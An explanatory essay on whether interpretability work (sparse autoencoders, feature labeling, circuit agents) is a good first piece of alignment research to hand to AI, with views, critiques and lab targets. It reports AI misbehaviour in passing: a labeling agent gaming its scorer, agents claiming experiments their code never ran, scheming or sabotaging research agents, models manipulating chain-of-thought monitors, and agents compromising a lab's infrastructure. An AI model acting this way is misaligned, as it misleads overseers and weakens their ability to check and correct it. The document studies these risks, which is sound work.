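# Automated interpretability as a test of handing alignment research to AI

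## What automated interpretability is and what is being delegated

Automated interpretability is the use of AI systems to work out what the parts of a neural network do. The network under study, called the subject model, is usually a language model. Its developers design the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers that produce the model's behavior, and nobody writes down what those numbers are for. Interpretability research tries to explain them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines it as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, whereas ordinary testing looks only at outputs. People did most of this work by hand until 2023, when OpenAI had one language model write short descriptions of the neurons in another. AI systems have since progressed to running experiments, and then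 to carrying out whole investigations.

Interpretability is a branch of alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and finding out when they don't. Researchers in other branches develop training methods, test models for deception, or look for ways to supervise systems whose output people can't fully check.

People want AI to do this research mostly because human researchers aren't keeping up with AI development. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI development is getting faster and more automated while research on how models work remains largely manual, so the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them keeps widening. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) names human expertise as the bottleneck. Interpretability also looks like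 a convenient place to start delegating research to AI. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on joint work with Xiaoyan Bai and Ari Holtzman, calls it a "dream problem" for research agents because most experiments need only a model and some computing power, and a researcher can test a claim by changing the model and watching what happens.

### Neurons, features and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which the network's layers then modify one after another. A neuron is a single computing unit in one of those layers, and it outputs one number at each token, called its activation. Barez and colleagues give a very simple example, a neuron whose activation is large at the word "blue" and close to zero everywhere else. If forcing the activation up or down also moves the model's output toward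 or away from blue things, a researcher can label the neuron "blue" and go on to the next one.

Researchers have often found neurons that respond strongly to several concepts with no connection a human can see. A popular explanation is that models store more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many neurons. Much of the field therefore moved from studying neurons to studying features. A model's activity at one token is a list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with one axis for each number. A feature is a direction in that space that researchers take to stand for one concept. One feature in Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, is associated with Portuguese text. This feature, whose catalog number is 41424, is the example used from here on.

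Somebody has to find these directions, and the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activity of the first. One half of it, the encoder, turns the subject model's activity *h* at a token into a very long list of feature activations *z*, nearly all of them zero. The other half rebuilds the activity by adding up the matching directions:

*h* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

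Here *d*₁ is the direction of feature 1, *z*₁ is how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant. Training balances close reconstruction against keeping few features active. The standard version minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the activations, where λ sets how heavily feature activity is penalized. For a token in a Portuguese sentence about buying fruit, the sum might contain a direction for Portuguese, one for food, and dozens of others that are harder to name. The complete list of directions is called the SAE's dictionary.

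The output of this process is "feature 41424, activation 26.33", which doesn't include the word "Portuguese". A person or an AI still has to add a label, which is a short description in words.

Activations show which texts a feature goes along with, but not whether the feature affects the model's output. Researchers can test that by steering, which means adding the feature's direction *d* from the dictionary to the model's activity *h* while the model is writing. This replaces *h* with *h* + α*d*, where α sets the strength of the push. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI agents find features, includes an example with feature 41424, the Portuguese feature. Asked to introduce itself in two sentences, the unsteered model begins "I am Gemma, an open-weights AI assistant". With the Portuguese direction added, it begins "Olá! Eu sou o Gemma, um modelo de linguagem".

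A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one task. The textbook example uses two attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another. If a text mentions Ada Lovelace near the beginning and later reaches the word "Ada" again, the first head has already recorded at the earlier "Lovelace" that "Ada" came just before it. At the new "Ada", the second head finds that record and raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next. Neither head would be much use alone, and a description of only one would leave out its purpose.

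Doing this by hand would take too long. The Gemma dictionary that contains feature 41424 has 131,072 features and covers only one layer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) mentions a dictionary for GPT-4 with 16 million. At five minutes a feature, one person working full time would need more than five years for the Gemma dictionary and more than six centuries for the GPT-4 one. A person would probably need more than five minutes to write a label that survives any testing. Circuits have fewer parts, but each part takes longer. Haklay and colleagues note that explaining the circuit behind one narrow task has typically taken several researchers a substantial amount of time.

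### Three levels of delegation

The most modest task to delegate is writing labels. A labeling pipeline is a fixed procedure in which one AI model, the explainer, writes labels from examples, and another, the judge, scores them. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes, describes OpenAI's 2023 version. A program ran the subject model, GPT-2 XL, which was small and already old, over 50,000 pieces of text and kept the 20 on which each neuron was most active. The explainer, GPT-4, received some text with the neuron's activation at every token and wrote a short explanation. Another model, given only the explanation, then predicted the neuron's activation at each token of other text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Other pipelines use a cruder test, in which the judge receives a shuffled mix of texts and must identify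 from the label alone which ones activated the feature.

If feature 41424 went through such a pipeline, the top 20 excerpts would presumably all be in Portuguese. The explainer would write something like "Portuguese text", the judge would predict high activations on Portuguese and low ones elsewhere, and the program would go on to feature 41425. The procedure would not test a Spanish sentence unless one happened to be in the sample, because a person decided beforehand what evidence the explainer would see. Haklay and colleagues use this to distinguish this kind of system from the next. In this kind, humans define the experiments and the language model automates the analysis.

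An agent, meaning a language model that runs in a loop with tools, removes that restriction. It issues a command, reads the result, and uses it to choose the next command. An interpretability agent runs experiments on a subject model this way. An early example was MAIA, which Atkinson and Feucht also describe. MAIA studied image models. When asked what neuron 42 activates for, for example, it could fetch the images that activated the neuron most, generate new images, edit them, and check the neuron's response again.

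Haklay and colleagues built an agent of this kind to study circuits. A person supplies the task and the list of components. For each component, the agent reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses to explain them, and requests further experiments with a reason for each, until it reaches a final hypothesis. One of its tools is activation patching, which replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another to see how much the model's answer changes. HyVE, the agent in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), also studies one component at a time. It plans what to observe, writes and runs the code, forms a hypothesis, and designs an intervention to test it. If the evidence refutes the hypothesis, the agent starts on a new one while still able to see the refuted one. Goodfire, an interpretability company,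 says in its post *You and Your Research Agent* that the most important tool for this work is a code notebook the agent can operate itself.

When humans study a circuit, this loop is the least standardized part of the work. Sharkey and colleagues list the steps: define a task, break the network into components, find the components that matter for the task, work out what each one does, and validate the whole. When they wrote, software already helped find the relevant components, but working out what each one does depended on researchers' intuition and on experiments they designed for the case at hand. Published papers usually reported only the resulting description, not the loop.

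In the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, an agent receives a concept and has to find the matching feature among 131,072. Labelling goes the other way, from feature to concept, but the experiments that would test a label are much the same. For the Portuguese task, the model Kimi K3 wrote four sentences and measured feature 41424 on each.

| Test sentence | What it helps rule out | Activation of feature 41424 |
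|---|---|---|
| Portuguese: "Yesterday I went to the market to buy fruit" | (the target) | 26.33 |
| The same sentence in English | A feature for markets or shopping | 0.00 |
| The same sentence in Spanish | A feature for Romance languages in general | 1.80 |
| An English sentence about Portugal | A feature for Portugal as a topic | 0.00 |

Nobody told the agent to use these sentences. The benchmark's evaluator ran the steering afterwards, so in this case the agent could not use it to test its own choice. Other systems allow this. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) steers a feature on request. For each hypothesis, it also writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that should not, scores the hypothesis on seven measures, and revises it based on the lowest scores.

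Their system already goes partly toward full delegation, because a user can type "find features selective for Spanish text" without knowing any feature's number. Full delegation looks like the agent specified in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which takes a research question and produces a complete report with methods, experiments, results and conclusions. The agent searches the literature, forms hypotheses, writes and runs the code, analyzes the data and repairs experiments that fail.

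Mechanist, the system that Wang and colleagues built, does this for interpretability with four agents under a coordinating program. A person describes a topic, and the hypothesis agent proposes claims to test, drawing on a database of 13,000 studies of how AI models work. The experiment agent picks data, models and measures, chooses techniques from a library of 32, and runs a small trial before the full experiment. The verification agent checks that the reported numbers come from experiments that were actually run, and that supported conclusions hold when the method, dataset or model changes. If something fails, the iteration agent sends the hypothesis or the experiment back for revision, and the cycle repeats until the work passes or the revision budget runs out. People set the objective and the criteria, and can step in during the process. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*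 (2026) sets a version of the task for AI research in general, giving agents the central question of a good unpublished paper, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The unpublished paper's authors then grade the results.

Suppose the agent is asked what determines the language Gemma answers in. The question doesn't mention any features, so the agent would have to think of looking for language features and find feature 41424, the Portuguese one. It would then have to compare this feature with its Spanish counterpart, establish whether it only registers the language of the prompt or also influences the language of the reply, and trace what later layers do with it. The feature might end up as one paragraph of the report, based on test sentences that the agent wrote, ran and read by itself.

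### Which steps change hands

A research project in any field has five steps: choosing the question, designing the experiment, running it, interpreting the result, and deciding whether to believe it. The last two are easy to confuse. Concluding "Portuguese, and not Spanish" from scores of 26.33 and 1.80 is interpretation. Deciding whether to believe that conclusion means asking whether four sentences are enough, whether Galician would have scored just as high, and whether we would base a safety decision on the label.

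| Step | Labeling pipeline | Agent with an assigned component | Agent with a research question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Person | Person | Person sets the topic, agent picks the hypotheses |
| Designing the experiment | Person, once for all features | Agent | Agent |
| Running it | Fixed program | Agent | Agent |
| Interpreting the result | Explainer | Agent | Agent |
| Deciding whether to believe it | Judge gives a score, person decides what score is enough | Agent decides when to stop, person accepts or rejects the conclusion | Agent checks its own work, person accepts or rejects the report |

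The bottom row is the least clear-cut. A person formally has the last word in all three columns, but some decisions are always made before the work reaches that person. A judge's score replaces a check by eye. An agent that stops experimenting has in effect decided that its evidence is sufficient, and Mechanist has a separate stage for making that decision.

Barez and colleagues propose that automated methods do the finding, ranking, explaining and routine checking, while human experts set the scope, audit any flagged cases and a random sample (5 percent in their example), and draw the conclusions. How much an auditor must review per sampled item depends on what was delegated. A pipeline's label comes with about 20 excerpts and a score, while one component in the circuit study by Haklay and colleagues involves an average of 14 tool calls over four or five rounds, with the agent's reasons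 for each.

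## Four views on giving interpretability to AI first

Researchers disagree about whether interpretability is a good first piece of alignment research to hand to AI. Some think it's close to ideal, because the experiments take few resources and researchers can test the results. Others doubt the tests, or the methods the AI would use. Still others expect AI to do well at the measurable parts of interpretability, but wouldn't infer much from that about the rest of alignment research. These views can overlap. Chenhao Tan, for example, has made one of the clearest cases for automating the field, but also thinks nobody yet knows how to evaluate the AI systems that would check the results.

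### Hand it over early

The argument for delegating interpretability early is that the experiments need only a computer, an agent can test causal claims by intervening on the subject model, and labels are scored, so people can see whether the work is improving. The AI systems doing the work also keep getting better. If all of this is right, it makes sense to hand the work over now, even if the first results are poor, and expect the results to improve as the models do.

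OpenAI made a version of this argument when it released its neuron labels. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and OpenAI wrote in its announcement that "we want to automate the alignment research work itself". The approach was attractive because it would scale with AI progress, since better assistants would find better explanations. There was already some evidence for this. Average scores rose when a more capable model wrote the labels, and rose again when GPT-4 came up with counterexamples to its own labels and revised them. The vast majority of labels still scored poorly, and GPT-4 did worse than people, but someone who expects the explainer to improve every year can accept low scores because they are rising.

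OpenAI wanted models to eventually form and test hypotheses the way a human researcher does. By November 2025, general-purpose agents such as Claude Code would look for a circuit in a given model when told to, and ready-made toolkits covered many of the experiments, as Chenhao Tan points out in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*. Tan also wants to use the field as a testbed for AI in research and development generally. Researchers could study, under fairly realistic conditions, how agents should divide a limited computing budget between experiments and whether they deliberately underperform or sabotage research. This gives even people with little interest in how models work internally a reason to automate interpretability early.

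Goodfire adds some reasons from its daily use of agents. Several agents working on the same open research question tend to try different approaches, whereas agents writing the same piece of software waste effort or get in each other's way. One useful finding can justify running all the research agents, and if they all reach the same conclusion, they have replicated the result. Agents also know something about nearly every field. A machine learning specialist might see nothing special in a genomics model behaving differently at the sequences TAA, TAG and TGA, but an agent recognizes them at once as the three codons that end a protein.

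Goodfire also argues that unreviewed experiments do less harm than unreviewed software. When agents write a large application that nobody understands, people can no longer fix it themselves and have to keep using agents. But researchers can leave an experiment unread and still work on related questions. Goodfire calls such unreviewed experiments "shallow" validation debt.

Agents might also explain features that people had given up on. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* suggests that some features seem uninterpretable because people and pipelines have usually tried to explain them in a single attempt. Its agents refine their explanations through repeated experiments. On difficult features, they predicted activations with 7.7 percent greater accuracy than existing automated methods, and they explained some features that had looked opaque to the researchers. Waiting also has a downside if, as Wang and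 colleagues argue, the rest of AI development is being automated anyway.

People who hold this view know that review is a problem. Goodfire says that research has no equivalent of a software test suite, that its agents are biased toward optimism, and that human checking is the main limit on how many experiments it can use. Chenhao Tan thinks that by 2025 the bottleneck had already moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. The proposed remedy is more automation. Tan's group is building MechEvalAgent, an agent that checks whether the code follows the plan, whether another agent can rerun the work and get the same finding, and whether the finding holds in new settings. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) calls for AI evaluators to examine the code and data alongside the paper, because agents can produce written research in very large volumes.

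### The checks are weaker than they look

A high score is only reassuring if wrong labels get low scores. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) use a small example to show how a wrong label can score well. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but the explainer labels it "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's procedure scored a label on ten excerpts, five on which the neuron was very active and five chosen at random. The first five all contain "2000", so the label does well on them. The mistake can only show up if one of the random five contains "2001".

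If a share *p* of all excerpts contains "2001", the chance of that is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ ≈ 5*p*.

With one excerpt in a thousand, this comes to about half a percent, so the half-wrong label would get a perfect score roughly 199 times out of 200. The same thing would happen if an explainer labeled the Portuguese feature "Portuguese or Galician" and Galician didn't activate it, because random excerpts contain hardly any Galician.

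Huang and colleagues also distinguish information that a model encodes from information that it uses. They apply activation patching to prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" to see whether a neuron that responds to years also affects the model's answer. A score based on predicted activations doesn't test this, so a label can score well even if the neuron doesn't affect the output.

Good labels can also score badly. In the fall 2025 cohort of the research program SPAR, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared labels by human experts with those from Delphi, a widely used labeling pipeline. For one feature, an expert wrote that it activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'". A judge then used each label to guess which sentences activated the feature, and was right 59 percent of the time with the expert's label and 97.5 percent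 with Delphi's. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' labels were better, and that the qualifiers in them led the judge to make mistakes. They also built an agent that could see its own scores. On one feature, it rephrased its label 45 times in a row for a 2 percent gain, without running another experiment. They write that everything they tried drifted toward gaming the scorer.

Researchers can also check an agent by giving it a problem that people have already solved and comparing the answers. Haklay and colleagues did this and came to doubt the method. The published answer may be incomplete, or only one of several reasonable interpretations, so an agent can lose marks for a correct answer. The comparison covers only conclusions, so an agent that guessed gets the same mark as one that designed careful tests. The agent may also know the answer already. The model behind Haklay and colleagues'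 agent could list the parts of one famous circuit from memory. Even when a model hasn't memorized the answer, it can often use what it has read to guess roughly what the explanation will look like. Researchers have also thoroughly studied only a few circuits, which limits the answers available for comparison.

Evaluators can compare an agent's answer with a published one only where one exists, and the agent may have already read it. Haklay and colleagues suggest a partial solution that needs no human answer. If an agent claims that two components have the same function, a program can swap their weights and check whether the model's behavior stays about the same. They call this a proof of concept, and it tests whether components belong together rather than whether the agent has described them correctly.

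None of these researchers thinks AI should stay out of interpretability. Huang and colleagues say that automatic labels can be useful for exploring hypotheses. But they conclude that a high score, or agreement with a published paper, isn't enough to justify relying on a result, and that anyone basing decisions on such results needs to know how often they are wrong. On this view, better evaluation has to come before automation, or at least keep up with it.

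### The method itself is in doubt

Even if the checks worked and agents did exactly what a careful human interpretability researcher would do, some people would still worry, because they aren't sure what that researcher's results mean.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. According to the paper, many of the main interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery, have the same problem. They can return plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper demonstrates this with a randomized copy of BERT, an older language model, run on 300 sentences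 from film reviews. Parts of the network's activity correlate with whether the review is positive, although the network contains no mechanism for judging reviews.

That mistake arises because anyone who examines enough correlations will find some by luck, and ordinary statistics can easily correct it. The paper focuses more on cases in which several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well, a problem that statisticians call non-identifiability. Large networks often have more than one route to the same answer. If a model has two such routes, either of which is enough, one researcher might find route A, switch off everything else, see that the model still answers correctly, and publish A as the explanation. Another might do the same with B and get the same result. A third might switch off only A, see no change because B takes over, and conclude that A doesn't matter.

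Automation would make this worse, because the chance of finding a spurious explanation that fits grows with the number and complexity of the hypotheses considered. An agent that can try a thousand hypotheses overnight is likely to find some that fit by accident. Replication by other agents wouldn't help much if they all used a method that would return a result even on a random network. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that people who rely on unstable findings about circuits may become unjustifiably confident that a model is safe.

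Some researchers also doubt what the agents produce. Huang and colleagues question whether ordinary language is precise enough for explanations. For example, people disagree about whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2003, so that explanation itself needs clarifying. Huang and colleagues also suspect that single neurons are the wrong unit to describe. Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect something similar about features. Every labeling method they tried did worse on features with diffuse activation patterns, which they take as weak evidence that the features, rather than the explainers, limit performance.

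*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a simplified model of the network, useful to the extent that it supports prediction and control. It also proposes running every analysis on a randomized version of the same network for comparison. For delegation, this mostly affects the order of work. If people don't yet know which findings mean anything, the field needs a way to tell before it needs more labor, and automating the research first will mainly produce more findings that are just as uncertain.

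### Research that humans can't mark

The remaining argument grants that AI may do well at whatever people can measure. It concerns what happens when people then take that success as a reason to hand over the rest. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, make this argument in most detail in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*.

In the plan they have in mind, a developer uses its current AI agents, generation N, to study how to align generation N+1. This work leads to an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that N+1 isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys N+1, and it joins the workforce that assesses N+2. The process repeats up to systems far more capable than any person, with people doing less of the research each time.

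This could fail because the agents are scheming from the start and sabotage the research, or because nobody finds a way to align N+1 and everyone knows it. Bowkis and colleagues set both cases aside and argue that even honest agents could produce a convincing but wrong assessment.

Their first premise is about crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, while fuzzy tasks don't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably tell whether a picture contains a bus, even though nobody can define exactly what makes it contain one. The troublesome fuzzy tasks are those on which human judgment is systematically flawed, as when nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travels through an invisible medium called the ether.

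They argue that alignment research depends on tasks of this kind. Researchers can't safely give a dangerous model the chance to do serious harm and see what it does, so they study stand-ins: honesty tests, model organisms (models deliberately given a known property), and probes of internal activity. Interpretability supplies some of these. Running a probe is a crisp task, but deciding what its result on today's model implies about a much more capable successor is fuzzy and hard to supervise. Even automated testing for bad behavior, which looks crisp, requires judgment about which behaviors to look for and how to read a transcript.

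Combining evidence is also hard, because papers can share assumptions. Suppose ten papers each conclude that N+1 isn't scheming, and each has a one in five chance of missing a model that is. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory has a one in five chance of being wrong in a way that invalidates them all, that chance is one in five. An assessment that treated the errors as independent would then be badly overconfident, even if every paper stated its own uncertainty correctly. Some shared assumptions, such as two papers using the same interpretability technique, are easy to spot, but others aren't.

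Human research has these problems too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect them to get worse with AI:

- Developers train agents partly on human approval. This removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones that they don't.
- Agents make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model it is testing.
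- Agents that share weights and training data will tend to share errors, which makes their results more correlated than those of separate human teams.
- There will be much more research to read, and reviewers will be under pressure to read it quickly.
- The solution for a very capable system may depend on arguments that no human can follow.

In most fields, researchers eventually discover their mistakes, because later experiments fail or something in the world doesn't behave as expected. In alignment, an overly optimistic assessment leads to the deployment of a misaligned system, and by the time anyone notices the error, it could be too late to correct it. So agents would have to do these tasks well the first time.

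Developers can't use human ratings to train agents for this, since the premise is that human ratings are wrong in systematic ways. One alternative is to train agents on something easier and hope that the skill carries over. For example, a developer could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that it becomes good at designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent has learned to predict the results of bad tests. Developers also can't measure how well the skill carried over unless they can grade the harder task. Bowkis and colleagues are unimpressed that models already do well at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, because people can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers can train for it directly.

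The other alternative is scalable oversight, which covers methods that help people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided. These methods usually break a hard judgment into easier ones, for instance by having two AI systems debate until they reach a single disputed point that a person can decide. Some of the smaller judgments will still be hard, such as how much an experiment on a particular model organism reveals about N+1. The smaller judgments are also probabilities that depend on one another, and existing methods have no satisfactory way to combine them.

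Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must become reliable at hard-to-supervise work before anyone depends on them for it, and that both ways of making them reliable still have unsolved problems. Even an excellent record at labeling features or finding circuits wouldn't be enough to show that an agent is reliable at such work.

### Delegating only what people can measure

One reply is to delegate only the problems that people can measure well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument as a reason to choose their tasks carefully. They use automated alignment researchers (AARs), Anthropic's term for AI agents that propose, run and analyze alignment experiments. The agents look for training methods that reduce known problems such as deception or giving in to a user's false beliefs, and scores on public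 benchmarks determine which methods succeed. The agents never see the test questions, and a separate benchmark that they don't know about tests whether an improvement holds elsewhere.

Such problems still take up a lot of researchers' time. Someone has to propose a fix, train a model with it, and check that it works in other settings without damaging the model's abilities, often many times. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what they find. An AAR cost them about $4 an hour, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. If this works, it doesn't matter much whether agents ever learn to make the difficult judgments, because researchers would have more time to make them.

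Chen and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that their benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in deployment. The agents also can't work on a failure until someone builds a benchmark for it. The arrangement depends on people continuing to choose the measures. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually propose their own measures, and a flaw in one would spread to all the research that optimizes for it.

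The reply works for interpretability only if the field is one of the well-measured problems. It has plenty of scores, but Huang, Haklay and their colleagues dispute whether those scores measure the right thing.

### Where the views part

Most of the disagreement comes down to nine questions.

1. Is a finding easier to check than to produce? If a reviewer has to repeat the experiments to know whether a label is right, delegation has moved the work without reducing it.
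2. How often are agents right when they design the experiments themselves? The informative cases have a known answer that the agent couldn't have read or easily guessed.
3. Do agents report honestly what they did? Chenhao Tan describes agents that claimed to have removed components and measured the effect when their code did no such thing. How common this is matters a good deal, and so does whether reviewers catch it.
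4. How far do errors spread? Goodfire's "shallow" debt stays harmless as long as nobody builds on unreviewed results.
5. Is the method sound? Faster research with a method that also finds explanations in random networks is of doubtful value.
6. Are correct explanations useful? Barez and colleagues report that current tools for looking inside models haven't given interpretability agents clear gains, so an agent might do as well by just questioning the model.
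7. How much time is left over after review? Running costs of a few dollars an hour mean little if an expert then spends a day on the output.
8. Does success carry over to research that people can't mark? The case for starting with interpretability is much stronger if it does, but delegating the measurable parts could still be worthwhile if it doesn't.
9. How fast are the agents improving, and at what? OpenAI was betting in 2023 that better models would bring better explanations. Bowkis and colleagues can accept that and still worry, because better models may also make mistakes that are harder to find.

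## What the laboratories planned and what they did

Some AI companies have acted on the argument for delegating early, and a few set dates. The table lists the main targets related to interpretability or automating alignment research.

| Plan | Announced | Target date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | July 2023 | July 2027 | OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 |
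| OpenAI: an automated AI research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | OpenAI reached it |
| OpenAI: an automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | Not yet due |
| Anthropic: interpretability that reliably detects most model problems | April 2025 | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Google DeepMind's interpretability team: complete reverse-engineering of networks | No single announcement | None | The team gave it up as its main aim in 2025 |

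### OpenAI's first plan

OpenAI's neuron labels of May 2023 were part of a plan it had published nine months earlier. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) divided the work into training AI systems on human feedback, training them to help people evaluate other systems, and training them to do alignment research. Its authors, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, hoped eventually to hand almost all of the mental labor to models, though they gave no date, while human researchers spent more and more of their time reviewing the models' work. The plan depended on their belief that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it. They also admitted that OpenAI was underinvesting in interpretability, and that the least capable model able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use.

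The neuron project was an early attempt to have AI do alignment research. Just over 1,000 of its 307,200 labels, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or higher, and most of the neurons those high-scoring labels described weren't very interesting. The technique also worked less well at explaining larger models, a bad sign because it has to keep up as models grow. OpenAI wanted to move on to circuits, and eventually to examine its largest models for safety problems before and after deployment. It conceded that the techniques were far from revealing something like dishonesty.

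Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured. The plan was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" first, then use vast amounts of computing power to run it at scale.

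Before trusting the automated researcher, OpenAI planned to search its behavior for problems and use automated interpretability to search its internals. Neuron labeling, which in May had been an example of research that AI could take over, was by July also supposed to help check the AI doing the research. The labels' scores at the time did not justify relying on them that much. OpenAI did plan to test its checks by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that its techniques caught the worst kinds of misalignment. It also said that solving the problem included producing evidence that would convince other researchers.

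The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes half a dozen people familiar with the team as saying that the team never received anything close to the promised share, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity. One said nobody ever told the team whether the promise meant 20 percent every year or 5 percent a year for four years. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, replied that they would put more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical approaches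 to future ones.

The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. But by August 2024, all three people who wrote the 2022 automation plan, Leike, Schulman and Wu, had left OpenAI. Fortune (2024) listed Schulman and Wu among the departures, along with Steven Bills, who had worked on the neuron labels.

Superalignment is weak evidence that alignment research can't be automated, though people sometimes cite it in arguments for that view. OpenAI stopped the project ten months into a planned four years, amid a dispute over resources and priorities, and before anyone had built the automated researcher. OpenAI didn't keep its promise of computing power, and the research idea went largely untested. The only part of the record that counts much against the idea is the low neuron scores, which predate the team.

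### OpenAI's second set of dates

In October 2025, OpenAI set new targets, this time for AI research in general. It wanted an automated research intern by September 2026 and a researcher by March 2028 that The Decoder described as fully autonomous and able to run its own projects. Altman said OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

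OpenAI reached the intern target on time. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published that September, defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in OpenAI's research organization. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company's computing power had also grown substantially.

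Those figures cover a lot of delegated work, but of a limited kind. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning was a minimal share of what the agents wrote. People still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. Of the five steps in a research project, agents were running experiments and doing some of the design and analysis, while people chose the question and decided what to believe. A system that met the 2028 target would presumably take over much of those last two steps.

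Alignment is still one of OpenAI's stated reasons for building an automated AI researcher. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, includes "building an automated AI researcher, iterating with it on the alignment problem" in the first of OpenAI's three priorities. He gives interpretability a smaller role than the 2023 plan did. To check its models, OpenAI has relied mainly on monitoring their chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. This doesn't require neurons, features or labels. OpenAI's evaluations now indicate that it can rely on this monitoring less and less, partly because models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any. Pachocki wants to combine monitoring of the written reasoning with monitors that have direct access to the network's internal activity. This would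 restore something like the 2023 plan's validation step, but with trained monitors instead of explanations.

The old worry that AI assistants could be dangerous has also become more practical. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models it intended to deploy. Some research continued under tighter controls. A laboratory that delegates its alignment work to such agents has to secure its own systems against them, which reduces whatever time the agents save.

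### Anthropic's goal for 2027

Anthropic's best-known target is about what interpretability should achieve, with automation as one of the means. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in April 2025 that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was worried about timing because he thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

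Amodei also wrote in the essay that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. This is nearly the same achievement as the 2027 goal, so 2027 seems to be Anthropic's target and the later range closer to what Amodei expected.

It will be hard to say whether Anthropic has met the goal. To show that it can detect "most" problems, it would have to know how many a model has, including those nobody has found. Researchers know the number when they have planted the problems themselves, as in an exercise Amodei cites in which several teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. For an ordinary model, they would have to use results on planted problems to estimate how many of the natural ones they can detect. "By 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year.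 Neither date has come, so the goal can't yet be counted as a success or a failure.

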